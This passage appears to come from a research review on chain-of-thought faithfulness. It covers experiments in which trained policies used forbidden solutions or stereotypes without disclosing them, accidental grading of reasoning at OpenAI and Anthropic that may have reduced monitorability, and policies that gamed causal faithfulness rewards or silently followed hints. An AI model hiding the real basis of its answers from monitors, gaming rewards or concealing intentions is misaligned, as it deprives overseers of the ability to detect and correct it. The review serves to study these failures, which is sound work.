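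| Policy | Maths correct, with / without solution | Stereotyped, with / without profession |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 80.3 / 53.9 | 57.5 / 49.2 |
| After DPO, 8B reward model | 90.6 / 55.5 | 67.6 / 57.5 |
| After DPO, 27B reward model | 92.9 / 53.9 | 72.7 / 50.8 |

These maths results are much stronger evidence than the best-of-16 results. After training with the larger reward model, the policy solved no more problems on its own than before, but its accuracy rose by 12.6 points when the solution was in the prompt. So it had learned to make better use of the forbidden solution. There was no test problem for which the policy acknowledged using the solution in most of its responses.

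In maths, however, training didn't make admissions of using the solution rarer. Among the policy's most likely responses, they rose from four out of 254 to six with the larger reward model and nine with the smaller one. Admissions were almost absent before training and remained rare as the policy's use of the solution increased.

Ferreira and colleagues also counted unfaithful explanations one question at a time. With y as the response when the cue is present and y′ as the response when it is absent, an explanation is unfaithful if

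pred(y) = cued answer, pred(y′) ≠ cued answer, and ack(y) = false

where pred is the answer given and ack records whether the response acknowledges the cue. By majority vote, the unfaithful share in maths rose from 27.6% to 39.0% with the larger reward model and 35.8% with the smaller one.

An answer can also change by accident when the prompt changes, which would inflate this count. That isn't a problem for the 39.0%, which equals the whole difference in accuracy (92.9 − 53.9). There were therefore no problems that the trained policy got right only without the solution, and random changes would have produced some.

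Chance affects the pronoun results more. The original policy's most likely responses met the criterion in 13.7% of cases, but the profession raised the stereotyped share by only 4.7 points. At least 9% of the answers must therefore have changed in the opposite direction, and many of the 13.7% may also be due to chance. The two reward models also led to different results here. By majority vote, the unfaithful share rose from 12.7% to 26.0% after training with the larger model but stayed at about 12% with the smaller one.

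### Telling the reward model when the cue mattered

The researchers' fix gives the reward model evidence of whether the cue changed the answer. For each response, they sample another one to the same question with the cue removed. If the comparison suggests that the cue changed the answer, they add a sentence to the original response in which the policy appears to acknowledge using the book's solutions or a stereotype, and then score the response. The broad version adds this sentence whenever the two answers differ. The narrow version adds it only when the policy gives the cued answer with the cue present but not with it removed.

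In best-of-16 selection, the narrow version reduced maths accuracy from 93.3% to 87.4%. Since accuracy was 78.2% with no solution available, this closed

(93.3 − 87.4) / (93.3 − 78.2) = 5.9 / 15.1 ≈ 39%

of the gap. For pronouns it closed 65%. The broad version closed only 9% and 25%.

The next table gives the share of unfaithful explanations (%) by majority vote after preference training.

| Reward model | Maths | Pronouns |
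|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 27.6 | 12.7 |
| 8B, ordinary | 35.8 | 12.4 |
| 8B, broad repair | 33.5 | 3.5 |
| 8B, narrow repair | 29.9 | 4.4 |
| 27B, ordinary | 39.0 | 26.0 |
| 27B, broad repair | 34.6 | 11.1 |
| 27B, narrow repair | 34.3 | 15.2 |

Both the broad and the narrow repair helped in all of these comparisons, though the policy still ended up less faithful in maths than before training. The repairs failed only on the most likely responses to the maths problems after training with the larger reward model. The unfaithful share of those responses rose from 24.8% to 29.1% with the broad repair and to 25.6% with the narrow one.

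The repair mainly discourages the policy from using the cue. It does little to encourage disclosure, because the extra sentence appears whether or not the policy had already disclosed using the cue. In the best-of-16 maths responses, the disclosure rate rose only from 1.2% to 1.5% with the narrow version.

It also relies on a single comparison response, so its result can be wrong by chance. The policy gets many of the problems wrong without the solution, so a response that worked out the answer honestly may receive the added sentence just because the comparison attempt failed. If the comparison attempt happens to succeed, a response that copied the solution doesn't receive the sentence. The developer also has to know in advance which cue to remove, which is easy when the researchers inserted it themselves.

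### From whole responses to single steps

Ferreira and colleagues' reward models gave one score to each whole response, not to each step. The incentive to leave out an answer's real basis should carry over to step rewards if the step grader also marks down admitting it. The step "Solution 3 in the book gives D" would then score low, while the steps of a derivation of D would score high. A model might even learn the omission faster from step rewards, because the penalty falls on the sentence that contains the admission. A single score for the whole response doesn't identify which sentence lowered it.

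Some step graders would not penalize that sentence, though. A PRM trained to find mathematical errors might mark it correct as a true statement about the prompt, and then there would be no conflict. The reward models in this experiment were trained on preference data that included safety instructions, so they were unusually likely to detect a broken rule.

The experiment also lacks a policy trained on answers alone. Such a policy would have had the same reason to use the solution, which leads to right answers, but would have lost no reward by disclosing it. Without that comparison, one can't tell how much of the increased reliance on the solution comes from scoring the explanation. There were almost no admissions before training, which suggests that an answer-only reward might have left most of the problem in place.

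Finally, an explanation can be unfaithful in this sense even if every step drives the answer. Suppose the policy copies the worked solution into its chain of thought line by line and reads the answer off the last line. Every line may be valid, and changing one might well change the answer, but the text doesn't show where the lines came from. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on a text-only score can increase reliance on an undisclosed cue, but it doesn't show that the written steps stopped affecting the answer. It is more plausible that they stopped doing so in the pronoun setting, where the stated reasons often fit either pronoun.

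### Accidental grading at OpenAI

AI companies have some reason not to let graders see chains of thought at all. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that training directly against a monitor that reads the reasoning can lead a model to omit revealing thoughts. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a note to its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 saying that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had accidentally trained on the chains of thought of some of their models.

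OpenAI found its mistake when it built a system to detect such training automatically and ran it on past runs. In some of those runs, language models that graded whole attempts had access to the policy's chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI shared a draft of its investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published its assessment in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

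OpenAI concluded that substantial damage was unlikely, and gave three kinds of evidence. First, access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores. Graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly.

Second, the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. The score comes from a set of tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The score can register a decline, since OpenAI's later Astra model scored lower than earlier ones on the company's standard tests, according to the documentation quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*.

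Third, OpenAI deliberately graded the chain of thought in experiments and looked for changes in how models reasoned. It tried various amounts of this training, and none changed the properties it measured. In all but one of the experiments, more samples had their chain of thought graded than in the training of any of the released models.

### How far the reviewers agreed

Redwood Research mostly accepted the conclusion. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have added. The remaining concern was mostly about rare statements that none of the tests would detect.

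Suppose a policy mentions a goal of seeking power in one affected attempt in a thousand, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. The policy could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning. The graders' scores would be almost identical with and without access, and the monitorability score wouldn't change. Redwood's reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%. Even then, the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. We would mainly lose evidence that the model had such goals.

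The agreement between graders sets an upper limit on the pressure, but a loose one. If two graders without access disagree 3% of the time just because of their prompts, the comparison can't rule out that access changed the score in 1% of cases. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be

1.5% × 1% = 0.015%

of attempts. This sounds negligible, but Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 0.015% is 1.5 billion. The reviewer thought it plausible that this exceeds the amount of reinforcement learning in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. (For the scenario with one attempt in a thousand, the review gives the same 0.015%, but the correct figure is a tenth of that.)

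A better measurement would be the size of the effect on the reward, not just how often graders disagree. Redwood's reviewer assumes that the pressure scales roughly as

N_eff = N × (σ_CoT / σ_total)

where N is the number of affected attempts, σ_CoT is how much the score varies because of the chain of thought, and σ_total is how much it varies altogether. If the first is a ten-thousandth of the second, ten million affected attempts would change the chain of thought about as much as a thousand attempts graded on nothing else. The reviewer asked OpenAI to publish the average difference that access made, relative to the overall spread of rewards, which would allow outsiders to estimate this ratio.

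OpenAI's deliberate grading experiments partly answer the objection because they apply more pressure than the accident did. Redwood found them compelling for the properties OpenAI had tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model might need much less training to stop mentioning a rare bad intention than to change its general tone, and the reviewer wanted experiments on properties of the first kind.

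The assessment also depends on trusting OpenAI. The company added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication, but it kept the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons and made some claims without sharing the evidence. The reviewer thinks the case would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure people.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic

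In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had let reward code see chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave no percentage for them at the time.

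A grader can receive a chain of thought without scoring it. For example, code that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will give the same reward whatever the reasoning was. But in some of the affected episodes, the chains also reached preference models, which score text for how good it seems, and those scores could well change if the text stated an intention to cut corners. Anthropic didn't know whether the error had significantly changed the model's reasoning, but thought it was plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing its reasoning.

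In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could solve much longer mathematics problems with a chain of thought than without one. Replacing its reasoning with a paraphrase didn't reduce its performance on mathematics, so the model was apparently using the meaning of the text rather than a code hidden in the wording. These results suggest that the model still relied on its written reasoning after the training error, at least in mathematics. They don't show whether that reasoning had become less complete, because Anthropic reported no comparison with a copy trained without the error.

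Anthropic had little confidence that any leading model fully explains its reasoning. It claimed only that if a topic is missing from the text, the model probably isn't doing long chains of reasoning about it, because models can do only a limited amount of serial computation between tokens. That limit does little to prevent the omissions in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, since a model can copy an answer or associate a job with a gender without a long calculation.

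Anthropic later revised its estimates. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes figures from the company's August report.

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning that Anthropic trained on |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The estimate for Mythos Preview had fallen, but the list of affected models had grown. Anthropic said it had found more sources of exposure after believing it had removed almost all of them. Mowshowitz therefore treats the figures as lower bounds.

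According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic now believed that the exposure had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, based on the model's results on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without getting caught. The company saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. Both findings can be true, because a model can get better at keeping a particular secret without its ordinary explanations becoming less accurate. They also make Anthropic's case more worrying than OpenAI's, though the two companies' percentages aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's figure counts attempts scored by an affected grader, while Anthropic's also includes episodes in which the reward code had access to the model's reasoning but may not have used it.

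### Pressure without a grader that reads the reasoning

Fixing these errors doesn't remove every pressure on the chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that rewarding outputs alone can have a similar effect to training against a reasoning monitor.

Models can also inherit habits from their predecessors. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves learned from older ones. Some of the earliest models in that line had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones. Redwood's reviewer thought that inheritance and the effects of output rewards could each plausibly matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading, and warned against focusing too much on keeping chains of thought away from graders.

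## Whether the causal role of steps can be rewarded directly

Critics of step rewards object that a grader who reads the reasoning can't tell whether the policy used it. This objection favors outcome rewards only if policies trained on outcomes rely more on their written reasoning. If they don't, a developer could instead measure how much the answer depends on the reasoning and include that measure in the reward.

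### What happens under outcome rewards

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used outcome rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on each of 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and exercises whose answers a program can check. They took two measurements before and after training.

*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) is a finer version of the truncation test. The researchers cut the reasoning after each token k, make the model answer at once, and record p_k, the probability of the answer it originally gave. If p_T is the probability after all T tokens, then

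CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A CIR near 0 means the model would have given the same answer at almost every point where the researchers cut the text.

*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether the text contains enough to reach an answer. The researchers delete any statement of the answer and give the remaining text t′ to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question q and once without it:

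SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

where ŷ is GPT-4o mini's answer. Yu and colleagues call this measure permissive, because reasoning can pass with steps missing. Unlike CIR, it is a text-only score.

After training with outcome rewards, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which suggests that the model's answer was effectively fixed before it began to write. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

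Some of the reasoning had also become useless to a reader. On a task of rearranging grids of numbers, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On futoshiki, a logic puzzle similar to sudoku, Llama-3.2-3B ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions. Almost any step grader would have rejected that text, but the model might then have learned to write a derivation that had no effect on its answer.

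The researchers suspected that the models could do many of these tasks without reasoning, so they trained other copies to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copies that answered directly were about 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the copies that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. This fits the view that a policy uses its steps when it can't get the answer without them. Results on the hardest problems in MATH also fit this view, since outcome rewards raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

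With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, SR generally improved, but CIR still ended near 0 on some tasks. Reasoning text can therefore be clear yet have little effect on the answer, even when training doesn't reward clarity.

These results remove one possible argument for outcome rewards, but they don't show which kind of reward is better, because Yu and colleagues did not train a policy on the correctness of its steps.

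### Examples and rewards that raised both measures

Yu and colleagues found ways to make the reasoning matter more. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended close to 0, they had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step explanations. They trained the small model to imitate these explanations, without the final answers, before training it with outcome rewards.

| Examples imitated first | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
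|---|---|---|
| none | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached between 50% and 63% in the runs with more examples. Imitating worked solutions is a form of process supervision, so this result is evidence for process supervision. Imitation gave the policy a method it could carry out in writing, and outcome rewards then strengthened that method.

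The researchers also tried adding either measure to the reward, with no examples:

R = R_out + α · SR  or  R = R_out + β · CIR

With both weights set to 1, accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone, and rewarding one measure generally improved the other. The SR reward depends only on the text, yet it raised CIR, meaning that the answers depended more on the reasoning. This is the opposite of what the critics' strong claim predicts. It is only one case, with a small model and a reward for sufficient rather than correct reasoning, but it shows that text-only rewards don't always favour idle steps.

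A policy could have raised SR by copying the question into its reasoning, because GPT-4o mini would then have the question both times. To check for this, the researchers removed paraphrases of the question and measured SR again, and found that it had still improved.

### How policies gamed the first causal rewards

A reward based on a causal test depends on how much the outcome changes when a damaged version replaces the original reasoning. A policy can increase this difference by making the original more useful or by making the damaged version less useful.

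Suppose a solution has ten steps of equal length, and the model becomes certain of its answer after the third. The probability of that answer is near 0 at the first two cuts and near 1 at the others. CIR is then about 0.2, if the divergence is in bits so that its maximum is 1. If the policy holds back the decisive step until the end, CIR rises to about 0.9, although the reasoning is no better. (Progress rewards that add up over a solution don't have this weakness, because the intermediate values cancel.)

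*CRoS* describes this kind of gaming in Gemma-3-4B, another small model, trained on two kinds of logic and number puzzle. One version received CIR as an extra reward, and another received an *early answering* reward, the share of cuts at which the model gave a different answer. Solutions to new puzzles averaged 1,890 tokens with outcome rewards alone, 350 with the early answering reward and 316 with the CIR reward. A judging model classed 52% of the steps as informative under outcome rewards, but only 41% and 31% under the two causal rewards. Fewer than a third of the solutions under either causal reward explicitly derived their answer.

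A policy that writes little useful reasoning has to guess more, and a guess can easily change when the text does. Both policies solved 34.2% of new puzzles, compared with 41.8% for the policy trained on outcomes alone and 37.0% for the model before training. The gap was much smaller on the kinds of puzzle used in training, where the policy trained with CIR solved 32.5% and the outcome-trained policy 34.5%. This may partly explain why Yu and colleagues, who tracked accuracy on the tasks they trained on, saw no loss.

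A third reward, based on mistake insertion, had a different side effect. The policy was rewarded when an inserted error changed the answer, so correcting the error reduced its reward. The share of solutions with signs of self-correction, such as the word "wait", fell from 18% under outcome rewards to 12% under this one. In a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. Accuracy on new puzzles was 43.0%, so this reward did less harm overall.

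The mistake-insertion reward did measure at least part of what it was meant to measure, because a policy that follows every error to its conclusion does depend on its steps. But good reasoning sometimes requires a policy to ignore what it has written. A policy can therefore make its reasoning worse by raising its causal score, even without gaming it. Policies can also game the score, much as they game a PRM's score.

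### Shuffling the steps

The researchers behind *CRoS* designed their own reward to avoid the problems of removing or corrupting steps. They keep every step but change the order. The score for a solution with reasoning s is

F = ℓ(s) − (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(s̃ⱼ)

where ℓ(s) is the average log-probability of each token in the policy's answer, given the question and s, and s̃₁ to s̃_M are shuffled versions of s. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 with the original order and 0.6 with each shuffled one, F is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. The experiments used two shuffles per solution.

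During training, the method ranks the correct attempts at each problem by F and gives the highest a bonus of 0.3 and the lowest a penalty of 0.3. Wrong answers get no bonus, so the policy isn't rewarded for reasoning that leads firmly to a mistake. When the researchers added the raw F scores to the reward instead of ranking them, the policy did worse than with outcome rewards alone, probably because the size of F varies so much between questions.

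On 500 problems covering five kinds of new puzzle, the shuffling reward raised accuracy to 46.8%, compared with 41.8% for outcome rewards and 43.8% for SR, the best of the earlier measures. On a larger set of 2,500, its lead over outcome rewards was only 1.3 points (44.9% against 43.6%). With a 12-billion-parameter model, the lead averaged 3.0 points across five levels of difficulty. An improvement over outcome rewards seems likely, but it is probably smaller than the 5 points measured on the 500 problems. Solutions were about as long as under outcome rewards, and 74% of them explicitly derived their answer.

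The effect on disclosure was larger. The researchers ran the hint test with wrong hints on questions the model had answered correctly without a hint. They also measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a hint.

| Reward | Acknowledged the hint (%) | Sycophancy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.2 | 10.6 |
| Outcome only | 18.8 | 13.9 |
| Outcome and early answering | 4.8 | 15.4 |
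| Outcome and CIR | 10.7 | 19.1 |
| Outcome and mistake insertion | 16.1 | 15.9 |
| Outcome and SR | 13.3 | 10.6 |
| Outcome and shuffling | 34.0 | 21.8 |

In one example, the model had to find the probability of getting exactly two heads in six coin flips. It correctly calculated 0.234375, then wrote that the metadata in the prompt gave 0.24609375 and that it would recalculate to match, and gave the wrong number as its answer. A reader can see from the text that the answer came from the metadata. The correct calculation had no influence on the answer.

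The policy trained with shuffling was the most open about hints, but also the most inclined to follow them. If the sycophancy rate counts the questions on which a hint changed the answer, the share of questions on which the policy followed a hint silently was roughly

21.8% × (1 − 0.340) ≈ 14%

compared with about 11% after outcome training and 8% before any training. (These products are rough because both rates are averages over four kinds of hint.) So a monitor would catch a larger share of the cases in which a hint changed the answer, but it might also miss more of them in total.

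The shuffling reward also made the model less likely to decline to answer. Compared with outcome rewards, it lowered refusals from 68.7% to 64.9%, from 7.6% to 4.0%, and from 50.7% to 47.1% on three sets of questions that test whether a model recognizes what it can't answer. The researchers suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning is more influenced by whatever that reasoning contains. It may come up with an answer while thinking about an unanswerable question and then repeat it. They think any reward for relying on reasoning may have this drawback.

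### Why sensitivity to order is not the same as being operative

Some steps drive the answer regardless of their order. To find how many chairs are in the hall, the model needs both 120 − 29 = 91 and 4 × 6 = 24, but it can write either line first. Swapping them should barely change the score because the argument still holds, even though the answer depends on both. A solution made of independent parts would therefore tend to score lower than one long chain of deductions, even if the model used every line in both solutions.

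Conversely, a policy might raise F by writing text that is easily disrupted by shuffling. A final line such as "so the total is 115" makes 115 very likely when it comes just before the answer, and perhaps less likely when shuffling moves it to the top. Shuffling can also make words such as "this" and "therefore" lose their meaning.

To test for part of this problem, the researchers took a sentence that revealed the answer and inserted it at different places in the reasoning. The shuffling score ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, which they call relatively stable compared with early answering (0.25 to 0.68) and mistake insertion (0.36 to 0.54). But these scores are on different scales, and in relative terms the shuffling score rose by about 70% from its lowest value to its highest, more than the 50% for mistake insertion.

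A more basic limit is that the probabilities in F come from a frozen copy of the original model, not from the policy in training. The score therefore depends only on the question, the reasoning and the answer, so the critics' weak claim applies here too. The frozen copy does have an advantage, because a policy that supplied its own probabilities, as it does for CIR, could raise its score just by getting worse at answering from incomplete reasoning.

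F is also a single number for the whole chain, so it gives no extra credit to the particular steps that mattered. It rewards solutions whose order helps a similar model reach the same answer. That seems useful, and the hint results suggest that it changes what a policy discloses, but it does not show that each step affects the answer.

### Withholding reward for steps after the answer is settled

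Instead of rewarding steps that matter, a developer can discourage the ones that come too late to matter. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, do this with a method called ProFIL. They stop the model after each step, make it answer, and find the first point at which it gives the right answer:

c = min{t : F(x, y₁:ₜ) = a*}

Here y₁:ₜ is the reasoning up to step t, F is the forced answer and a* is the right one. Every step after this *commitment point* counts as "theater". For example, if the model can give the right answer after the fourth of ten steps, the last six are theater.

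Forcing an answer after every step of every attempt would be expensive during training. Parekh and Goyal therefore trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict these labels from the internal activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the solution. If the average predicted theater p̄ reaches a threshold τ, the solution earns nothing:

r̃ = r if p̄ < τ, and 0 otherwise

The researchers note that a step can be correct and still come after the commitment point. Critics point to this gap between plausible steps and steps that drive the answer. A PRM could give full marks to the six late steps in the example, while ProFIL would treat them as a fault. The researchers regard the two methods as complementary.

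The effect was clearest on programming problems, where the share of solutions that the probe flagged fell from 26.7% under outcome rewards to 7.6%. A separate judge, GPT-4.1, which did not see the probe's scores, rated 73% of a sample as faithful, up from 49%. The researchers report reductions of 11% to 100% across four kinds of task, but the 100% is a drop from about three flagged solutions in 500 grade-school problems to none. The 11% reduction was on tool use, where the confidence intervals overlapped.

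Whether ProFIL improved accuracy on the programming problems depends on when and how accuracy is measured. The best result during training, from sampled solutions, was 37% with ProFIL and 30% without it. At the end of training, when each policy wrote its most likely solution, accuracy was 18.3% with ProFIL (24 of 131 problems) and 21.4% without it (28 of 131). The final gap is only four problems, and the researchers trained only one policy per condition, so chance could explain either difference.

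However, a real loss wouldn't be surprising. Rechecking a right answer changes nothing and counts as theater, but the same habit may lead the policy to correct a wrong one. The method doesn't penalize corrections that come before the first right answer, but it could still discourage the checking that produces them. Among the outcome-trained policy's solutions, the third with the most theater were right about 33% of the time, compared with about 9% for the third with the least.

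A policy can also pass the filter in the same way that it can raise CIR, by delaying the decisive step so that little text follows it. Parekh and Goyal checked for evasion by labelling new solutions with forced answers, and found that the probe still separated the two kinds perfectly. This is good evidence that the policy hadn't learned to fool the probe. But the test couldn't detect a policy that had learned to delay, because labelling with forced answers would also mark its steps as useful.

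Even for an honest policy, the commitment point is an imperfect guide to which steps drive the answer. An early step can also have no effect on the answer, and the researchers acknowledge that forced answering doesn't establish whether the visible reasoning caused the computation.

### A reward for dependence that changed nothing

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried to reward dependence on reasoning and found no measurable benefit. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Its reward was

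r = 1[decision correct] · (1 + λ · dep)

where dep is 1 if the decision after the full reasoning differs from the decision after a truncated version, and λ is 0.3.

Neither the quality of the decisions nor the property the researchers had tried to reward improved beyond the variation between training runs. To measure that property properly, they compared two changes to the reasoning. Cutting it in half changed 27.7% of the original model's decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference of 12.6 points is an estimate of how much the content of the first half helped keep the decision the same.

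| Policy | Dependence on content (points), by training run |
|---|---|
| Before training | 12.6 |
| Accuracy reward | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Accuracy and dependence reward | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

The dependence reward averaged 8.4 points and the accuracy reward 2.9, but three runs of each are too few to rule out chance. Comparing only the second run of each would have shown a gain of 18 points. Every trained policy also ended below the original model.

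The filler result suggests what went wrong. Without its usual reasoning, this model speaks up almost every time, even when it should stay silent. Disrupting the reasoning pushes the model back towards that habit, regardless of the text's content. A policy could therefore earn the bonus by depending more on the presence of some reasoning but no more on its content.

The formula has another weakness in tasks with only two possible decisions. If the final decision is right and the decision from the truncated reasoning is different, the earlier decision must be wrong. The bonus therefore goes to reasoning whose first part yields the wrong decision, and a policy that reaches the right decision early and keeps it earns less.

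A weak training signal could also explain the null result. In about 15 of every 16 groups of attempts, all the attempts received the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from. A run with perhaps five to ten times as much usable signal didn't lead to better decisions, but it tested decision quality, not dependence.

### When correctness and faithfulness rewards compete

All the methods so far assume that a developer can add a reward for the use of reasoning to a reward for correct answers. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, found that the combination can do worse than either reward alone. In their method, REMUL, a "speaker" model writes a solution, and the researchers keep the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its reasoning. Three "listener" models continue from each prefix to their own answers.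 The speaker earns a point whenever a listener reaches the speaker's answer, right or wrong:

r_match = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[aᵢⱼ = a]

where aᵢⱼ is the answer that listener i reaches from prefix j, and a is the speaker's answer. A "balanced" version adds 3 points if the speaker's answer is correct. The table averages the results for Qwen3-14B over four sets of reasoning problems. Hint use is the share of answers changed by a hint for which the reasoning cites the hint.

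| Training | Accuracy (%) | Hint use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 |
| Correctness only | 54.0 | 63.6 |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1 | 69.9 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8 | 63.7 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 |
| Hint use only | 46.4 | 78.4 |

Each reward improved its own target but worsened the other. The combined reward left the model worse on both targets than before training. The weights may have contributed, since agreement could earn nine points and correctness only three, but that doesn't explain why hint use also fell.

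REMUL avoids the clash by training for the two goals separately, first training the speaker on listener agreement and then using supervised training on the final answer alone to recover accuracy. In principle, the second stage could teach a model to give the right answer regardless of its reasoning. However, the truncation and mistake-insertion tests both showed that answers depended more on the reasoning than before training.

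Listener agreement doesn't directly measure the speaker's own use of its steps. The listeners see the question, so on an easy problem they will agree with a correct speaker after almost any prefix. The agreement reward also nearly opposes CIR, because it favors an opening that already points to the answer, while CIR favors keeping the answer uncertain until late. The conflict isn't complete, since the listeners can go on reasoning and CIR forces an immediate answer. Both count as rewards for faithful reasoning, so a developer has to decide which kind of faithfulness to reward.

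When the developer rewards the test itself, as in the last row of the table, hint use rises by 12.5 points and accuracy falls by almost 5. A model that has learned to mention hints may be no more likely to mention other influences.

Models that reason about images had a similar problem. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, call reasoning "faithful" when the answer agrees with its conclusion. As models trained with outcome rewards, their accuracy rose but this agreement generally declined. In one test, the researchers started the model's reasoning with a false statement about the picture. Some models then chose the right option even though their reasoning argued for a wrong one, which is strong evidence that the written argument hadn't determined the answer.

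Zhao and colleagues next gave credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning agreed with it, which helped keep the two consistent. To teach the model to resist misleading text, they also added captions and opening lines of reasoning to 40% of the training examples, half of them correct and half wrong. With both measures in place, training collapsed into a shortcut. The model learned to follow the helpful captions and openings, which easily produced right answers and matching reasoning, and did not learn to check them against the picture.

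This reward checked the text for consistency and did not measure whether the steps caused the answer. A causal measure wouldn't have prevented the shortcut either, because when a policy copies a caption into its reasoning and then answers from the copy, its answer depends on what it wrote.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the outcome reward as it is and change how the policy learns from it. Their aim is for information to pass from the prompt to the reasoning and from there to the answer, with no direct route from prompt to answer. A transformer gathers information from earlier tokens through *attention*, so one of their methods blocks attention from the answer to the prompt while the training algorithm computes its update:

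z_ij ← −∞ for every answer token i and prompt token j

where z_ij determines how much token i draws on token j. A gentler version leaves the calculation unchanged but stops training from strengthening those connections. Neither version pays the policy for a causal score, so the policy has no such score to inflate.

The researchers tested these and related methods on arithmetic problems with hints and on code repair tasks where a model could cheat the tests. Shortcuts and cheating became more visible in the reasoning, and in some settings wrong hints also misled the models less.

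Their attempts to measure faithfulness also suggest that rewarding a causal score is risky. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. One measure estimated how much the answer depended on the reasoning by blocking the answer's access to it. This measure ranked the distilled model above Qwen3-8B, the reverse of their order by acknowledgment rate. A second measure used gradients, which estimate how much the answer would respond to small changes in each token's input, and it ranked Qwen3-8B higher, as expected. Rewarding the first measure might therefore have made disclosure worse, even if the policy had not gamed it.

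Blocking the answer's attention to the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the words of the reasoning matter. The network can still attend to the prompt while it processes each reasoning token, and the resulting activations can carry information that the word doesn't express. The answer could then depend on those activations while the text describes different reasoning. Mendi and Bent's filler control would help detect this, because a model that gives the same answer after neutral filler replaces its reasoning didn't need the words.
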